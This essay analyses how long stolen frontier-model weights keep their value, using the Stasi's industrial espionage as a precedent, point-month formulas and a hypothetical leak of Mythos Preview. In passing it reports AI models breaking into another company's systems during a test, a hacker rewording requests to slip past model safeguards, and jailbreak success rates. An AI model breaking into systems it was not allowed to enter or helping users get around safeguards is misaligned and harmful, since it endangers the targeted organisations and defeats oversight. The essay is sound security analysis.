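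The Stasi did not choose its targets at random. If it spied most for industries that the government was also helping in other ways, those industries might have caught up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson tried to address this in two ways. They used only information from informants who were already active at the start of the period, since the Stasi could not have recruited them in response to later needs. Separately, they used the sudden loss of particular informants, which cut the flow of information to some sectors. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the main analysis.

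They also found that the amount of information stolen did not predict changes in West Germany's productivity gap with other developed countries. It probably would have if it had merely reflected how fast West German industry was changing.

In the working paper, a one-standard-deviation increase in stolen information cut West Germany's productivity relative to East Germany's by almost 7 percent over three years. A few high-quality items accounted for most of the benefit. In the published version, Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage, East Germany's productivity at the end of the Cold War would have been 13.3 percent lower relative to West Germany's.

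That is a substantial gain, but two decades of spying left most of the productivity gap in place. The working paper puts West German productivity in 1989 at 189 percent above East Germany's, so the East was at about 35 percent of the Western level. The published estimate of 13.3 percent implies that it would have been at 30 percent without espionage. The working paper estimates a smaller effect, with the gap rising only to about 195 percent without espionage. The published estimate is probably the better guide.

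In electronics, the Stasi's main target, the working paper puts the 1989 gap at 416 percent and estimates that it would have been 562 percent without espionage. The spying was valuable because it kept the gap from growing much larger, which is easy to miss when looking only at the gap that remained.

The results partly fit Nelson and Phelps's model, in which followers catch up faster when they are further behind. When a sector's gap was unusually large, more than half of the excess disappeared within three years. This may overstate real catching up, because a sector will also seem to recover quickly after one bad year. But stolen information helped most in sectors that were already close to the West German frontier, presumably because their engineers were better able to use it, which corresponds to a higher absorption rate in the model.

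Espionage also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research. Sectors that received more stolen information later filed fewer patent applications. In a news story quoted by OODA Loop, Meyersson called spying "a way to keep up" but "not a strategy to become a world leader". But patents are an imperfect measure of research, because an engineer may do a lot of work to adapt a stolen design and still have little to patent.

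The historian Kristie Macrakis has argued that East German industrial espionage ultimately failed, according to Georgia Tech, while Glitz and Meyersson call it a success in their working paper. They use different standards. The programme did not make East Germany a world leader in computing, which its leaders had set out to do in the 1970s, but it did help East German industry achieve more than it would have without the stolen information.

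### Copying without manufacturing

Soviet and East German engineers still had to make what they copied. Ryad employed 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 technicians and workers at 70 plants. East German engineers had reverse engineered the System/360 by 1970, but in 1973 the state computer maker, Robotron, was producing only 80 to 100 computers a year. In November 1986 the East German company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. The material informants delivered in 1988 only "partly" met the request.

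A thief needs chips to run stolen weights but no factory of this kind, and the copy is as capable as the original. The six years between IBM's first System/360 and the ES-1020 are therefore a poor guide to how long a thief would take to use a stolen model.

IBM's software is a closer parallel. Once the Soviet Union and its allies had adapted the System/360's operating systems to their machines, they could borrow programs that IBM and its customers had spent billions of dollars and tens of thousands of person-years developing. But Goodman found that they used fewer of the application programs than they had probably planned. Many computers had too little memory, too few people were trained to adapt the programs, and much of the software did not suit local needs. Someone who steals weights may also have too few chips to use them fully.

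Stolen weights may be less useful than stolen blueprints to someone trying to build the next product. Goodman distinguishes a technology, which is the knowledge needed to design and build something, from the product itself. The Stasi's informants supplied some of that knowledge, including how to manufacture chips. A model's weights are a finished product. They don't include the training data, the training code or the results of failed experiments, so a thief can run the stolen model without knowing how to train a better one.

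## Which quantity limits the value of stolen weights?

In the simplest case to analyse, a follower steals the leader's best model and can use it the same day, but learns nothing from it about building the next one and continues its own research exactly as before. A real theft may well affect that research, which would change the result. The theft's value on a later date depends on the best model the thief would have had by then without stealing anything.

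### The advantage, month by month

On the day of the theft the thief jumps from its own level, G, to the leader's level, F. Its advantage over the counterfactual is the whole capability gap, D. The stolen model then stays as it is, while the thief's own models gain g points a month, as they would have done anyway. After t months,

advantage = D − g·t

This reaches zero at the matching time, M = D/g, when the thief's own laboratory has built an equal model and the stolen copy adds nothing.

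This formula doesn't include the leader's speed, f, which determines how close the thief is to the leader. The leader pulls away from the stolen model at f points a month, so it regains its former lead of D points after D/f months, which is the trailing lag L.

Take the earlier example again, with the leader at 160 points and gaining 1.25 a month, and the follower at 154 and gaining 1.

| Months after the theft | Leader's level | Thief's own models | Advantage over the counterfactual | Gap to the leader with the theft | Gap to the leader without it |
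|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 154 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 162.5 | 156 | 4 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 4.8 (L) | 166 | 158.8 | 1.2 | 6 | 7.2 |
| 6 (M) | 167.5 | 160 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 170 | 162 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

After 4.8 months the leader is six points ahead again, as it was before the theft. Without the theft, the gap would have grown to 7.2 points by then, so the thief is still 1.2 points better off. Tracking only the actual gap would miss this benefit. L is how long the thief is closer to the leader than before the theft, and M limits how long the theft makes any difference.

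The advantage starts at D and falls in a straight line to zero over M months, so its total is the area of a triangle:

total advantage = ½·D·M = ½ × 6 × 6 = 18 point-months

A point-month is one extra point of capability for one month. Using the trailing lag in the formula by mistake gives ½ × 6 × 4.8, or 14.4 point-months, which is a fifth too low. Because L/M equals g/f, the error grows as the leader's speed increases relative to the thief's. If the leader improves twice as fast as the thief, the estimate is half the true figure. If the thief is gaining on the leader, the estimate is too high. For example, swapping the two speeds makes M 4.8 months and L 6 months, so the mistaken estimate is a quarter too high.

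The difference could have been large for Claude Mythos Preview. On the day Anthropic announced it, the best Chinese model had a trailing lag of 4.6 to 6.0 months, while the matching time projected from trend lines was nearly nine months. If a Chinese developer had stolen the weights that day and used its own lag to estimate their useful life, the estimate would have been only half to two thirds of the projected matching time. But if Kimi K3.1 Pro did match Mythos Preview in October, the matching time was six and a half months and the error would have been small.

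The 18 point-months are only an illustration, since real developers don't improve smoothly. If the thief released no new model until six months after the theft, and that model reached 160, the thief would have the full six-point advantage for all six months, a total of 36 point-months.

### What the thief needs the model for

Adding up point-months also treats every point as equally valuable, which is true for few uses of a model. Pilz and colleagues describe performance thresholds, where a modest improvement makes a model useful for something new. For example, a language model trained with little computation struggles to write a coherent sentence, while one trained with more can run a chatbot. A thief may need only enough capability for a particular job, or may need a model about as good as the leader's latest, whatever its level. Even with the same speeds and starting points, these two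 needs put different limits on the value of stolen weights.

| What the thief needs | What ends the benefit | Months |
|---|---|---|
| The best model it can get | Its own models reach 160 | 6 |
| A model at 157 or above | Its own models reach 157 | 3 |
| A model within 6 points of the leader's | The leader reaches 166 | 4.8 |
| A model within 3 points of the leader's | The leader reaches 163 | 2.4 |

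For a fixed job, the thief's own progress sets the limit. That limit is M at most, and less if the job doesn't require everything the stolen model can do. If the thief already has a model good enough for the job, the theft adds nothing. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes such a job. A hacker of modest skill used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Uren, a cybersecurity writer, thinks the same person could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on local hardware.

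A thief that wants to sell access to a stolen model has to keep up with the leading developer, because customers can compare the stolen model with the leader's current models. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee doubts that this business would ever be profitable, arguing that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. Stealing an unreleased OpenAI model might help briefly, but Banerjee expects that OpenAI would then release its best model and undercut the thief.

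States competing for economic or military power care about both kinds of limit. In August 2024, Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours asked Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center and led its study of weight security, whether stolen weights lose their value once newer models surpass them (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). Nevo said this depends on what the attacker wants. He agreed that later models matter if the worry is which country will have the most capable ones, but said that even then a theft might give a country "years of advantage relative to where they would have been otherwise".

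Nevo measured the advantage against the counterfactual, which is the right comparison even for a competitor, because a theft reduces the thief's gap to the leader by exactly as much as it raises the thief above its counterfactual. In the month-by-month table, the gaps to the leader with and without the theft always differ by the advantage. If every point of that gap matters to a state, the benefit lasts until M. It ends sooner only if the state has to be near the front to gain anything, as in a contest where most of the reward goes to the best model.

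An estimate of "years" now looks too long, at least for one theft that leaves research unchanged. It was more plausible for GPT-4, which took open-weight developers 14 months to match, but most matches since late 2024 have taken five to ten months. A state that could use neither a competitive laboratory's models nor open-weight ones might still gain years, but a state willing to steal a model would probably also be willing to download one.

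### When one model is already dangerous enough

Nevo gave a different answer for the misuse that concerned him most, someone using a stolen model "to do something terrible". He said that if a model can already help with an atrocity, it doesn't matter that its developer has a better one a few months later. His main example was biology, though in 2024 he thought it was unclear whether language models could make a decisive difference there.

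This is a strong reason not to use L as the limit for such a thief. A terrorist group isn't trying to keep up with Anthropic, and the stolen model is just as capable after Anthropic's next release. M still matters, because once the group could download an equally capable model, it could cause the same harm without the theft, even though the stolen copy remains dangerous.

The leader's later progress can still reduce the value of stolen weights by strengthening defences. Pilz and colleagues suggest that developers could use their best models to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. As defenders repair those flaws, a hacker with an old stolen model has fewer left to exploit, so the model's value to the hacker may fall well before M. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent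 designed with a somewhat weaker one. Nevo's answer therefore holds best where attack is much easier than defence, and needs more qualification for hacking.

Where defenders do make progress, a thief has a strong reason to act early, and the harm it causes inside the window remains after the window closes. At M the thief's capability advantage returns to zero, because it would have had an equal model by then even without the theft. But the theft let it use such a model during the window, when it otherwise couldn't have.

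Suppose a model can break into 100 computer systems, and defenders with early access to it repair 15 of them a month. An attacker who steals the model on the first day and uses it at once gets into all 100. An attacker who has to wait six months for an equal model finds only ten still vulnerable. After six months the theft gives no advantage in capability, but it has already allowed break-ins to 90 systems that would otherwise have been repaired in time. If the defenders repaired nothing, the theft would only let the attacker break into the same 100 systems six months sooner.

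So for the same matching time, a theft can either bring harm forward or cause harm that would never have happened otherwise. This depends on how well others use the time and whether the thief's opportunity would still exist later, which it might not for an attack planned for a war or an election.

Access to a network can also outlast the advantage that produced it. Nevo described the hack that began in 2019 through SolarWinds, a company whose software other organisations use to manage their networks. A group that investigators linked to Russian intelligence installed backdoors in 18,000 organisations and used them to plant malware in more than 200. The group had undetected access for about 14 months. The hack involved no AI model, but an attacker who gained similar access with a stolen model could keep it long after everyone else had matched that model.

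### What would have happened if someone had leaked Mythos Preview?

Events since April 2026 give some evidence of how much the time is worth. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it could build working attacks on software with little human help. Z.ai announced a rival, GLM-5.3, on 14 August and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Someone without a laboratory or access to Mythos Preview therefore had to wait a little under five months to download a model with a similar ability.

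*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisations Anthropic had selected found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in those months. Fasano, Fleischer and their colleagues work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its restrictions helped, and the vulnerabilities found may not all have been fixed. Still, if someone had stolen Mythos Preview in April and begun attacking with it, the defenders would have lost most of that head start.

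In the autumn, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview to everyone. Lambert thought hacking would have increased, but as "an acceleration" rather than "a step change in risk". Lambert's evidence was that little seemed to have changed more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights.

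Lambert (2026) revisited this view a few weeks later in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a run of serious flaws in widely used software came to light. Lambert largely kept to it but was "nervous about it", and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software. The post also quotes people who had expected much worse. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview, and Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that "it would be chaos".

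By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, defenders had spent nearly five months using Mythos Preview to look for flaws. They would have had no such head start in Lambert's scenario of a leak in April. A quiet September is therefore weaker evidence about an April leak than Lambert assumed. It is still some evidence against the most extreme predictions, since defenders can't have fixed everything.

Epoch AI's experiments support the view that plenty remained to exploit. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had found ways to break into six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 of computation each once they had set up the tests. Attackers previously needed considerable expertise or special access to a frontier model to do this. The same approach failed against Chrome. Ament and colleagues make no claim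 about whether attackers or defenders will gain more overall.

Lambert was also imagining a leak to everyone. A single thief who kept the weights secret would probably cause less total damage, because fewer people would have them. But defenders wouldn't know to hurry. They would keep planning for an open model to arrive months later, unaware that one attacker already had the equivalent.

### Whose matching time?

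The matching time in the formula, M, depends on the thief and varies widely. For a state with its own AI laboratory, M is the time that laboratory would have needed to build an equal model. A group without a laboratory could only have waited for a developer to release equal weights, so its M is the time until an equal open-weight model appears.

Suppose that the laboratory in the earlier example always publishes its weights two months after its own government can use them. The government has a model at 154 on the day of the theft, as before, and gains 18 point-months. The group has the model from two months earlier, at 152, so its advantage starts at eight points and lasts eight months. The group therefore gains 32 point-months, almost twice as much as the government gains from the same theft.

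Such delays have been short so far. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after it began selling access. But if more Chinese developers keep their best weights private, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max, groups without a laboratory will take longer to match a past frontier model, even if Chinese laboratories keep developing models at the same pace.

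A state with its own AI laboratory may have access to a better model than that laboratory has built, because it can also download other developers' models. Stolen weights should therefore be compared with the best model the thief could otherwise have used, from any source. For a European or Middle Eastern government, for example, that would often be a Chinese open-weight model rather than one from its own companies.

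A group without a laboratory will often lack chips too, so the comparison should include only models it could run. Someone with a single graphics card can run neither a large stolen model nor a large open one. A group that can rent a modest number of chips may find the open model cheaper to run. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI put the cost per task at $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Those are largely the developers' list prices, so a thief's cost of running Opus may differ, but they suggest why a thief with an easy job might not use the stolen model.

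Many people can pay to use the frontier model, so a thief gains little from owning the weights for ordinary work such as programming when the developer sells access cheaply. Ownership matters when the developer would refuse the request, report it or close the account, and how much it matters depends on how well these safeguards work. The hacker in Uren's example ran more than 1,000 sessions, in which GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and got around the safeguards by rewording the requests. A thief with the same goals would have gained very little from stolen copies of those models.

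Newer safeguards may be stronger. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. A determined attacker might find better techniques. But if paid access to frontier models is useless for serious attacks, an attacker's alternative to stealing weights is the best open-weight model, even when companies sell access to better ones.

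### Do close open models make theft pointless?

If open-weight models follow closely enough, nobody has much reason to steal weights. Banerjee argues this about resale. A thief might find another country willing to pay over $100 million for stolen weights, but the buyer could wait for an equivalent "if open-weight models are just a couple months behind". Banerjee describes the post as a quick overview, and the argument explicitly depends on how close the open models are.

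The condition matters even more than it seems to. Because D equals g·M, the total advantage can also be written as

total advantage = ½·g·M²

so it grows with the square of the matching time. With g at one point a month, a two-month matching time gives 2 point-months. Six months gives 18 and eight months gives 32. Moving the open models from six months behind to two, with the leader at a similar pace, would therefore remove almost nine tenths of the value. Banerjee is right that a two-month wait would make stolen weights a poor purchase.

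That isn't the present situation, though. The best guess for the trailing lag is about half a year, and whatever that lag is, the buyer's wait is the matching time. By Epoch AI's measure, eight points separated open and closed models in early 2026, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. At Moonshot's long-run speed of 13.8 points a year, a follower would need about seven months to gain those points, which makes the theft worth 28 point-months. Using Epoch AI's four-month lag as the matching time would give only 16, but that lag rests on a lenient test.

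The wait also varies by task, and the details matter most for hacking. In June 2026, Uren made a broader version of Banerjee's argument, writing that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" because open models were already so useful to hackers. The evidence supports this for routine hacking. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on a test of finding known flaws.

It is less clear that open models lag further behind in hacking than in general. Barry found a cyber lag of six to seven months, longer than Epoch AI's general figure, though the two may use different tests for a match. CAISI, however, found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. It still judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models, which had advanced a long way in the four months since the model that GLM-5.2 matched came out.

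Open models have been weakest at long, multi-step attacks. In UK AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 lagged further behind on simulated network attacks than on short tasks, and Kimi K3 fell well short of the best American models in the simulation that UK AISI and CAISI ran. The security company Irregular reports a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model could solve any of its long attack scenarios. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so later that year, but the strongest closed models still turned their skills into completed attacks much more reliably.

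The weights of a frontier model may therefore have been worth stealing in mid-2026 for a thief planning a long and difficult attack, even though an open model could already perform the individual steps. GLM-5.3 has since narrowed this advantage. It can build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview can, but Barry's lag suggests that it may still score below Mythos Preview overall. If the lag is counted back from GLM-5.3's release, GLM-5.3 matches closed models from about February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

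Uren's recommendation also gives a reason to care about a delay. Uren says that if everyone will eventually have a Mythos-class model on their desk, governments should concentrate on securing their systems. That work takes time, and UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as the time defenders have to do it. An attacker with stolen weights doesn't have to wait for open models to catch up.

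Not all defenders can use the best models in the meantime. According to ORF Middle East, a think tank, American developers limit their most cyber-capable models to a few hundred approved organisations. A thief with one of those models would be better equipped than most of its targets.

The argument from open models is weakest for models that the leader hasn't released. Counting Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff were already using in February 2026, widens that month's gap from about eight ECI points to almost 13. At its long-run speed, Moonshot would have needed about seven months from 24 February to match the best public American model and eleven to match Mythos Preview. Since the total advantage grows with the square of the gap, stealing Mythos Preview that day would have been worth more than twice as much as stealing the best public model. If Kimi K3.1 Pro truly matched Mythos Preview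 in October, the actual wait was eight months, which is still much longer than "a couple".

In another case, ORF Middle East reports, OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models had broken into another company's systems during an internal test. One was the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was more capable. Outsiders who compare open models with the best model on sale will underestimate what a thief could gain from a model like the second one.

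Banerjee also makes an exception for unreleased models, seeing "decent value" in stealing one that would greatly speed up the thief's own AI research, but doubting that other unreleased models would be worth as much. The speed-up could matter a great deal, but an unreleased model can be a valuable target without it, because the thief gets a larger and longer-lasting advantage than from a released model and could not have bought access to it.

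## When is a theft worth more or less than the matching time suggests?

The total of 18 point-months assumes that the thief uses the stolen model fully from the first day, never steals again and continues its own research unchanged. Real thefts will depart from all of these assumptions. Differences in how well the thief uses the stolen copy may increase or reduce the advantage, but it still ends at the matching time, when the thief would have had an equal model anyway. A theft can matter for longer only if it changes the models the thief builds itself, or if another theft follows.

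The table applies some of these departures to the same example, in which the leader has 160 points and gains 1.25 a month, and the thief has 154 and gains 1. Each figure shows how many points ahead the thief is of where it would have been without stealing anything.

| What happens | At once | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
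| Weights, with a month of set-up | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights that speed up the thief's research to 1.5 until its own models reach 160 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Weights and methods that raise the thief's speed to 1.25 for good | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| A new theft every three months | 6 | 6.75 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Weights, but the thief's own speed then falls to 0.8 | 6 | 3 | 0 | −2.4 |

### A stolen model that does research

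If the stolen model raises the thief's speed from 1 point a month to 1.5, the thief's own models reach 160 after four months instead of six, and its laboratory stays two months ahead of where it would have been. If its speed then drops back to 1, the lead is two points, as in the table. But the thief's own model at 160 may help with research as much as the stolen one did. In that case the thief continues at 1.5, and without the theft it would have reached that speed at month six. The lead is then three points, which is still two months.

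More generally, if the stolen model multiplies the thief's speed by s, the thief's own models reach the stolen level after M/s months, so

lasting lead = M × (1 − 1/s) months

| Research speed multiplied by | Own models reach 160 (months) | Lasting lead (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 4.8 |

However large s is, the lead in months can't exceed M, so the matching time limits both the lasting head start and the useful life of the stolen copy.

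The fivefold case comes from Banerjee, who imagines a future OpenAI model, used only inside the company, that makes AI research five times as fast. Banerjee thinks that stealing it would make it "dramatically easier for a lagging country to leapfrog" its rivals. In the example, the thief would be at 184 points after six months instead of 160, a gain of 24 points from a theft of six. But OpenAI, the leader, would have the same model, and if its research also became five times as fast, it would be at 197.5 by then. The thief would be much closer to the leader than it would have been without the theft, but would overtake it only if the leader held back or used the model less well.

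Banerjee's multiplier also holds only if the thief has enough computing power to test all the new ideas. Suppose the thief spends half the research time waiting for experiments, which a better model can't speed up, and the stolen model makes the rest five times as fast. The work then takes 0.5 + 0.5/5, or 60 percent, of the time it took before. Research is only 1.7 times as fast, and the lasting lead falls from 4.8 months to 2.4.

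Economists disagree about how tight this limit is. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI developers can replace computation with research labour. Its basic model suggests they can do so easily. A second version, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, suggests they can hardly do so at all, so extra researchers without extra chips would achieve very little. Both estimates rest on limited data, but the second seems closer to how leading developers behave, since they spend most of their computation on experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves this limit out but includes another, which is that researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. A thousand copies of one model might duplicate more work than a thousand people would.

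### How much do current models speed up research?

The evaluation group METR had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 to assess whether its AI R&D was accelerating. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on Anthropic's own version of the ECI 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Outsiders can't fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

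METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that means AI has made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. A thief with a matching time of six months would keep a lead of two and a half months if it got the same benefit. It would probably get less, because it already has its own models, or open-weight ones, that help with research. If those made it 1.4 times as fast and the stolen model made it 1.7 times as fast, the theft would speed it up by a factor of only 1.2, for a lasting lead of about one month.

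Anthropic also gets its speed-up with far more computing power than most thieves have. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much computation as outsiders do.

OpenAI's figures look more impressive. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with measures like the amount of code written, because research has many other bottlenecks. The agents are also unreliable. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in November they finished 46 percent of the tasks staff gave them that involved two to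 four hours of research work for a person.

Surveys have a similar problem. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR thinks value is closer to what matters for research progress, since people use AI for many tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Even the lower figures may be too high, because people in an earlier METR experiment overestimated AI's effect on how long their work took by 40 percentage points on average.

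Models do much worse when they have to run a whole project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each (a GPU-hour is one hour on one AI chip) to invent a better way to train a model. Researchers had recently published a method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of that method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable 5 achieved none of it. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents worked for six days on the questions behind two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected the results.

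Cost matters too. METR has compared how much an AI and a person must spend to get the same improvement in a contest to train a small language model quickly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls the first results underwhelming, though newer models may do better.

A model stolen in 2026 would therefore mainly help a thief that already has good researchers and spare chips. Even then, a speed of 1.5 looks optimistic if the thief already has models only half a year behind the frontier. A criminal group with no laboratory would gain nothing from this effect.

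### The stolen model as a teacher

A follower can already train its models on answers from the leader's ordinary service, so stolen weights are useful as a teacher model only to the extent that they offer more than those answers.

Someone with stolen weights can generate as many answers for training a student model as their chips allow, and the developer can't cut them off. That may not help much if the model is already on sale, since followers can probably collect enough answers without the weights. The weights also provide more information with each answer. A customer usually sees only the finished text, but someone running the model can record the probability it computed for every possible next token, so the student model can also learn how likely the alternatives were.

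Whoever holds the weights can also read all the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, much of which developers hide from customers. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers from the security company Xint move such reasoning from one model to another. This could make distillation cheaper, though it's unclear by how much. Theft most clearly helps when the model is unreleased, because followers can't query it at all without its weights.

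A thief can also train the stolen model itself further instead of using it to teach a student model, much as Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent. If all the thief's own improvements also worked on the stolen model, the thief would start from 160 instead of 154, gain a point a month, and stay six points, or six months, ahead of where it would have been. That lead is an upper limit because, although further training can improve a model a great deal, the thief would probably have to train its next generation from scratch, and the old weights would then be useful mainly as a teacher.

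This effect can last beyond the matching time because the student model keeps what it has learned. But the research speed-up also helps the thief reach 160 sooner with its own models, so adding the two effects would count some months twice.

### Weights and the methods behind them

Weights alone reveal little about how to train the next model. Banerjee thinks they reveal the architecture "but not much else". But if the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, a thief might get some of the company's secrets by asking the model about them, though one of Banerjee's readers doubted that this would work with current models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), adds that weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into them.

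Stealing training methods would bring a different benefit from stealing weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast the immediate capability that weights provide with the "generative advantage" of a training method, which a developer can use again for each new model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole this technique before it was published would not have gained a model to run, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards.

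In the example, suppose one thief steals only the weights and gains 18 point-months over the next six months. Another steals only methods, which raise its speed from 1 point a month to the leader's 1.25. The second thief's gain starts at zero and grows by a quarter of a point each month, so it needs a year to collect the same 18 point-months. After two years it has collected 72, while the first thief still has 18.

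That calculation assumes the methods keep the thief faster for two years, but few would. A single discovery is more likely to give a one-off saving. If the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls tenfold a year, a method that halves it is worth about 3.6 months of ordinary progress. The benefit ends when the thief would have found the method independently or read about it in a paper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some discoveries give an advantage for only weeks, while others might give one for years. The matching time of the leader's current model is a poor guide to which kind a thief has stolen.

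Methods are also harder to use than weights, because the thief needs the chips, data and engineers to train a model, or a buyer who has them. A description of the method isn't always enough, at least for an AI. In Owen and Bye's tests, models that had memorised or been given the published paper still failed to match its result. Experienced human engineers would presumably do better.

Banerjee expects that anyone able to steal the weights has "probably stolen many of your algorithmic secrets too". If so, the formula based on M undervalues a theft by a well-equipped laboratory, though it may still be about right for a terrorist group or a small state that can't train large models.

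### Stealing again

A thief that steals the leader's newest model every three months is never more than three months behind, plus the time it takes to get each model working, however slow its own research is. In the example, its gap to the leader averages just under two points over the year, compared with 7.5 without any theft. Its total advantage in the first year is about 67 point-months, nearly four times that of a single theft, and it keeps growing because the thief's own models would have fallen further behind without the thefts.

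For a thief who steals repeatedly, the interval between thefts replaces the trailing lag. The matching time still determines whether each stolen model stays useful for the whole interval. If the thief stole a model once a year and could match it in six months, the stolen copy would be useless for the second half of the year.

Repeated theft may also weaken the thief's laboratory, as espionage seems to have weakened East German research. If the thief in the example let its own progress slow to half a point a month, its own models would be at 160 after a year instead of 166. Once the thefts stopped, it would still have its last stolen model, but its laboratory would be six months behind where it would otherwise have been.

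### Chips, software and time

A thief with a single target needs few chips, since UK AISI's hacking tasks cost only about $15 each and Epoch AI's Firefox exploits about $1,000 each. A chip shortage matters much more to a thief who wants the model to do a lot of work, such as research or watching a whole population.

Owen and Bye's experiment used 3,000 GPU-hours for one attempt at one fairly small invention, enough to keep an eight-chip server busy for 16 days. A thousand such attempts would occupy that server for more than 40 years. They would take 30 hours on 100,000 similar chips, the number reportedly in the cluster Z.ai used to train GLM-5.2. Z.ai is well equipped compared with most possible thieves, but Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation in 2025. A Chinese developer with Anthropic's weights could run many copies, though probably far fewer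 than Anthropic could.

Those copies also compete with the thief's own training runs for chips. If the thief gave half its chips to the stolen model, it would need another 3.6 months to reach each new level, assuming again that the computation required falls tenfold a year. That delay is longer than the two months it gained by raising its research speed to 1.5. A shortage of chips can therefore shrink the advantage inside the matching time and even leave the thief behind where it would have been without the stolen model.

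A thief might also lack the program that runs the model. One participant in the online discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* guessed that rebuilding the program from the weights alone could take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how unusual the design was. The upper figure would make the weights worthless, but it applies only to a model full of unknown inventions. A laboratory that builds similar models would probably be near the lower end. But getting Google's open model Gemma to work properly took outsiders some effort, even though they had a paper describing it and a faulty version of the program. Participants also thought that a thief able to take the weights could very likely take at least part of the code.

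Any delay costs the thief the most valuable part of the window, because its advantage is largest at the start. If it needs d months to get the model working, then

total advantage = ½ × g × (M − d)²

With M at six months and g at 1, one month of set-up reduces the total by almost a third, from 18 point-months to 12.5, and two months reduce it to 8. The same delays would matter less for a model that would take the thief longer to match, which is another reason unreleased models make better targets. Set-up time doesn't extend the window, and it has no effect after M unless it takes engineers away from other work.

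### When the leader finds out

A leading developer that discovers the theft can't get the copy back, but it can make another theft harder. Banerjee therefore thinks the thief might get only "one chance", but wouldn't be surprised if it got many. A thief that hopes to steal again has to be careful how it uses the first stolen model. Selling access would be especially risky, because the developer could secretly train its models to react to a particular phrase and then test whether a suspicious new service reacts the same way.

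The leader can also warn software companies that an attacker has stolen its best model, so they fix flaws in their software sooner. That reduces what a hacker can do with the model before M but doesn't change M.

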